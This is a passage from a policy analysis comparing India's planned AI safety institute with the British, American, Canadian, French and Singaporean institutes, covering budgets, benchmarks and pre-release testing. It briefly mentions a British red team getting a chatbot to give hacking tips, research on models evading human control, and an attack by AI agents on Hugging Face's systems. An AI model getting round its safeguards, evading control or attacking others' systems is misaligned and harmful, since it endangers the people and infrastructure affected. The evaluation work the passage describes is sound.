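On 29 September 2026, President Trump and large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Some industry experts responded in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) that India should write its own framework to fit its languages, its scale and an AI sector that mostly builds applications. They wanted it to cover deepfakes and cyber-attacks but disagreed on whether voluntary measures would be enough. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) describes a hybrid of voluntary and binding rules.

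Scarce resources are probably the best argument for the current priorities. Frontier developers and foreign institutes already spend heavily on testing the most capable models, but nobody abroad is likely to check whether a farming assistant gives women worse advice in Marathi. On such a small budget, India can add more to global knowledge by running local checks like this one.

The case for giving frontier models equal attention became much stronger during 2026. Lalitagauri Kulkarni made it in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). India's central bank had identified AI as a new kind of operational risk. In April the American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. In June the United States imposed export controls on two later models, Claude Fable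 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Less than two weeks later, it restored access for over 100 trusted American companies and institutions.

Kulkarni concluded that India needs institutions that can assess such models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. This is persuasive on cyber-attacks, since hundreds of millions of people depend on the same digital payment system. But an Indian institute can't test a model that American export controls keep from foreigners, however skilled its staff. It would need an agreement with the developer or the American government, which may be harder to get than a laboratory.

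Indian officials have started to share these worries. In July 2026 Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the government was aware of cyber threats from AI, according to webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). In October Shrivastava mentioned both Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face, and said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails. MeitY then cited developments in advanced models when its consultation paper on regulation was late, the Hindustan Times reported on 6 December. The projects do not yet reflect these worries, understandably, since IndiaAI chose their themes in 2024.

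The two positions overlap more than they seem to. If criminals used an American model to attack Indian hospitals, the harm would be as local as that of a deepfake scam. The institute could begin its frontier work by testing whether models can help attack Indian infrastructure, and leave more distant risks to others for now. Even that would need more than the pillar now offers, because testers have to run a model through long hacking exercises many times, and a grant of 1 crore rupees without computing power would cover little of this work.

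### Are there Indian safety benchmarks?

Both kinds of work depend on good benchmarks. Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur, which leads two of the thirteen projects, said in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date", Business Standard reported. He added that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India.

Vatsa's charge is too strong if taken literally. Sahoo and colleagues (2024), mostly at IIT Bombay, published *IndiBias*, a benchmark that measures whether language models favour stereotypes about caste, religion, gender and other traits in Hindi and English. The Mission itself treats bias as a safety problem, since four of its safety projects are about it. Vatsa could reply that *IndiBias* is not fully independent, because the team built part of it by filtering and translating an American dataset. His charge would also be easier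 to defend if he meant tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber-attacks.

His complaint about use is more serious. A university team can write a benchmark in about a year, but developers will report their scores on it only if customers, regulators or competitors give them a reason to. The institute could give them a reason by adopting a few Indian benchmarks as its standard tests.

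The pillar has put little money into benchmarks so far. The study of gender bias in farming models is the only one of the thirteen projects with benchmarking in its title, and the stress-testing call excludes "one-off benchmarks lacking reusability". That exclusion is sensible, since public test questions tend to end up in training data, after which high scores mean little. But it also means a team with a good set of questions in Tamil would have to build a testing tool around them to get a grant.

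A shared collection might be cheaper. In December 2025, IIT Madras hosted a two-day meeting on an "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South, an open store of datasets, tools and benchmarks (IIT Madras, 2025). Ravindran chaired the working group behind it, and a director of the IndiaAI Mission took part. The meeting was held to prepare for the AI Impact Summit that India was to host in February 2026, and the commons was then still a proposal.

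## How the design compares with other countries' institutes

Other governments have built their AI safety institutes in roughly three ways. The United Kingdom has a central laboratory with its own testers. The United States put a small unit inside its standards agency, while France, Canada and Singapore, like India, built on existing organisations. None of the five appears to have the power to stop a company from releasing a model, so they all depend on developers' cooperation.

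### The British laboratory

Britain's AI Security Institute, launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release. It also studies how much a model can help with cyber-attacks, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could evade human control. At late-2024 exchange rates, the institute's annual funding is about 35 times the five-year funding of India's Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

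The UK institute has tested more than 30 models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT. It publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report and offers Inspect, its software for running tests, for free, so an Indian Cell could use it too.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the British institute influences companies without having legal powers over them. Its red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips. The team shares such results with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back, but this arrangement works only while developers want to cooperate.

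### The American unit

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, including helping industry write voluntary standards, assessing foreign models and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons.

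The US center gets 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still has access to unreleased models. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. A testing team can therefore be much smaller than Britain's and still get this access, at least in the country where most of the developers are based. The US center's budget is still about 20 times the Indian pillar's yearly average.

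The center's recent history also shows how easily a government can stop its own testers from publishing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Later that month, after reports that the center had to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The restriction may not have covered Chinese models at first, since the center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the first reports.

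ABC News reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, and that the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that three senior officials would move. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope the move will bring it more money. India's institute would be exposed to similar interference because it belongs to the ministry that promotes AI.

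### Institutes built on existing bodies

Canada's institute is the closest match to India's. It opened in November 2024 with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). A dedicated office in the innovation ministry oversees the research agenda and works with partners abroad, and other organisations do most of the research.

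Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes two streams of work. In the first, researchers propose their own projects and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research manages the funding. In the second, the government directs projects through the National Research Council, a public research organisation. Thirteen projects have begun in this second stream, on subjects such as deepfakes, autonomous AI agents and benchmarks.

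India's thirteen projects resemble the first stream, and its Cells are meant for work like the second. The Canadian arrangement probably suits assigned work better, because a public research organisation employs people to do what the government needs.

When Canada's institute opened, the government had not decided whether to seek access to models before their release, The Logic reported. The institute has since signed an agreement on safety research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer. In June 2026 the government committed 50 million dollars to expanding the institute, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said one aim was "to conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". This suggests that the government found the original arrangement too weak for testing, although it may simply have wanted to expand all of the institute's work.

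France inaugurated its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, the day after India's announcement. INESIA brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the digital regulation experts at PEReN and the measurement laboratory LNE. Two government departments lead it, one for defence and national security and one for enterprise. According to Campus France, the government set up INESIA without creating a new legal structure, so India's institute may not need a separate legal form to start work.

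But INESIA's members were already public bodies with technical staff. By the time INESIA opened, LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations (LNE, 2025). Inria has since started a research programme on evaluating AI with a budget of 13.5 million euros, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That is about six times the Indian pillar's five-year budget.

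Singapore took an even simpler route and made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj noted in 2024. The Indian equivalent would be to make one promising Cell the hub. The centre has since written a guide to testing whole AI systems, including the software around the model. The guide and recent papers by the French and Canadian institutes appear in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

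The table compares the five institutes with the Indian plan. Total staff numbers are hard to establish for the distributed institutes because many of the people involved work for partner organisations.

| Country | Who runs the tests | Money | Access to unreleased models | Examples of published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical staff of its own | £66 million a year | Agreements with the major developers | Trends report, Inspect testing software |
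| United States | A small team, with other agencies | $10 million a year | Agreements with at least three developers | Assessments of Chinese models, before it stopped publishing |
| Canada | National Research Council and other partners | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million committed in 2026 | Unclear, but has a testing agreement with Cohere | Research agenda on AI-generated content |
| France | Four public bodies | Total unclear | Unclear | Paper on priorities when resources are limited |
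| Singapore | A university centre | Unclear | Unclear | Guide to testing whole AI systems |
| India (planned) | Cells in partner organisations | 20.46 crore rupees over five years for the whole pillar | No agreement announced | No test results announced |

### Testing a frontier model before release

To compare the two designs, suppose a developer offers the British and Indian institutes a new frontier model three weeks before release. The Indian institute's response in this hypothetical is inferred from the call for partners and the grant terms for stress-testing tools.

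The developer would first want an agreement on what the testers may see, keep and publish. The British institute already has agreements with the major developers and could start quickly. India's hub would probably have to negotiate one from scratch, and that agreement would have to bind every Cell that had access to the model. The three weeks could easily pass before testing began.

Sharing an unreleased model with the Cells would also create a security problem, because the model is valuable to competitors and criminals. A central team can vet one group of people and control access in one place. If eight Cells took part, eight organisations would need secure systems and vetted staff, and a leak from any of them could end the developer's cooperation. Some Cells might belong to the developer's competitors. The developer would probably insist on dealing only with the hub, but the hub in the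 Indian design has no laboratory.

The testers would also need a lot of computing power. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, if a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is only 18 per cent in ten attempts, but 98 per cent in 200. A tester who can afford only ten attempts would probably miss a danger that a criminal who can afford 200 would discover.

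Testing costs grow quickly. If testers give a model 50 hacking exercises with 20 attempts at each, and each attempt costs 50 dollars, the total is 50,000 dollars. Letting every attempt run ten times longer raises the total to 500,000 dollars, slightly more than the Indian pillar's average yearly budget. The IndiaAI Mission pays for thousands of graphics processors under another pillar, but these would help only if the developer handed over the model itself. More often, testers use the model on the developer's servers, and somebody has to pay for the computing time.

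Some tests also need specialists. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon takes a chemist with security clearance, and a good hacking test takes people who attack systems for a living. India has such people, but they may work in different Cells or in none. The British teams work together every day, so when a developer fixes a weakness they found, they can try to break the fix the next day. A hub that had to reassign the task and wait for a report would lose days each time.

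The network would be better than a central team at testing the model in many languages. To test whether the model refuses 500 harmful requests in each of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, the institute would need native speakers to judge 11,000 answers, including some that mix two languages. If each reviewer can judge 200 answers a day, 22 reviewers, one per language, would finish in two and a half days. Universities across India could find these reviewers much more easily than a central team in London or Delhi could.

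This work also needs less secrecy. Cells could prepare the questions in advance and run most of them on the day of release, when the public gets access. The hub could limit tests for weapons and cyber-attacks to a small vetted group. MeitY has not announced this division of work, but the hub could make it under its power to assign work.

### Can a network manage without a skilled core?

The example supports the main objection to India's design, that a network can't test frontier models without a skilled team at its centre. Without one, the hub would not know which tests to ask for or whether to trust the results, and developers would have nobody they could safely give access to their models.

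Defenders of the design can reply that India has too few specialists to confine them to one office. A coordinating body can borrow them from universities and companies for the length of a test, and it doesn't need to repeat work that richer institutes have already done.

The Canadian and French institutes both share experts across organisations, and Canada has used its partners for work on autonomous agents as well as deepfakes. Singapore has gained influence well beyond its size. In 2025 it gathered over 100 safety experts from 11 countries to agree on research priorities, according to *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

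But each of these institutes has some technical core to draw on. France's LNE and ANSSI have their own technical teams, Canada can call on the National Research Council, and Singapore put its whole institute in an established research centre. Their best-documented work is also in research, methods and joint tests. It is unclear whether any of the three has tested a leading frontier model before release, so their record can't be used to answer the objection on that point.

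Relying on results from abroad has become riskier. The American center has stopped publishing, and the new US cyber assessments are classified. Even friendly institutes hold back the most dangerous details. In its 2026 paper on disclosure, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold methods for breaking safeguards and datasets on cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. India might learn from a public summary that a model is dangerous without getting enough detail to protect a payment system or a hospital.

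Foreign testers may also never examine the combination of model, language and software that an Indian bank uses. Their results do not guarantee India access to the model, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed. According to Business Standard, Anthropic restored access for selected American organisations after strengthening its safeguards and agreeing to engage more closely with the US authorities. India had no role comparable to theirs.

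The objection is therefore right about frontier models, but India doesn't need to copy the British laboratory. A core of perhaps ten or fifteen people could handle agreements, security and the most sensitive tests, and leave the rest to the Cells. Some of the staff could come from the Cells, since each must already post one technical person to MeitY. If the hub chose some of these people for their skill in cybersecurity or model testing, and kept them long enough to work as a team, they could form the start of a core. The hub would still need far more money than the pillar has.

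INESIA's 2026 paper sensibly advises evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. It recommends that they then begin with light tests and go deeper only where these find something. For India, this might mean a quick check of every major model in several languages and an expensive cyber test of only one or two.

### The International Network and India's absence

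India could get better access to foreign work by joining an international network in which government institutes compare methods and run joint tests. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

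The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the official reason for the new name, which was that the science of measuring AI has to keep pace with the technology. The new name also left out "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from their own institutes' names. The change probably reflects politics as well as science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the American agency's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

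The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India was not on the list that the AI Security Institute published after the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, although the Governance Guidelines call for India's institute to represent the country in the Network.

It is unclear why India is not in the Network. India did not endorse the 2024 statement of intent that led to the Network, but neither did Kenya, which is a member. Kenya's membership also suggests that a country probably does not need a large laboratory or a frontier developer to join. A simpler explanation is that India's institute had not been formally constituted and had no known director to send, though India may also have preferred a forum with more developing countries.

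Staying outside the Network puts India at a disadvantage, because the Network works on problems that matter to India. In February 2026 its members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from one place to another. This is one of eight points in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Singapore and Britain have led joint tests in several languages. Canada contributed the work on Telugu, although an Indian Cell would have been an obvious choice, since about 80 million people in India speak the language.

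India can use some of the Network's work without joining. The members completed their first guide to best practice in 2026, and anyone can read it. It covers how to choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model, keep logs and make results comparable. If the hub required its Cells to follow the guide, it would have the common method that the published plans lack. Joining would also give India a say in the next guide, a place in joint tests and contact with people who have tested unreleased models.

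### The Trusted AI Commons

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India backed a broader and looser form of cooperation. The International Network planned to meet there, but the summit's declaration of 19 February 2026 does not mention the Network or AI safety institutes. Its main safety proposal is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices that all countries can use and adapt. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) describes the Commons as voluntary and non-binding. Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the declaration, including China, Russia and every member of the Network.

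The Commons closely resembles the "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South that the working group at IIT Madras had discussed two months earlier, and is probably the same idea renamed. It fits the Indian design well. A Cell that built a good test in Marathi could share it with other Cells and with countries that have no institute. Indian testers could also adapt tools from countries with similar problems, such as weak internet connections or languages with little written data.

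The declaration does not include a budget for the Commons or name an organisation to maintain it. Both matter because testing tools go out of date quickly, and somebody has to check whether a contributed benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. The Commons would also need to keep some questions private so that they stay out of training data.

The Commons, a public library of tests, could help India find out whether a released chatbot gives bad medical advice in Tamil, but it would not give Indian testers access to a frontier model before release. India would still need a trusted team and an agreement with the developer. Joining the Network would not guarantee either, but it would put Indian officials in regular contact with institutes that already have both.
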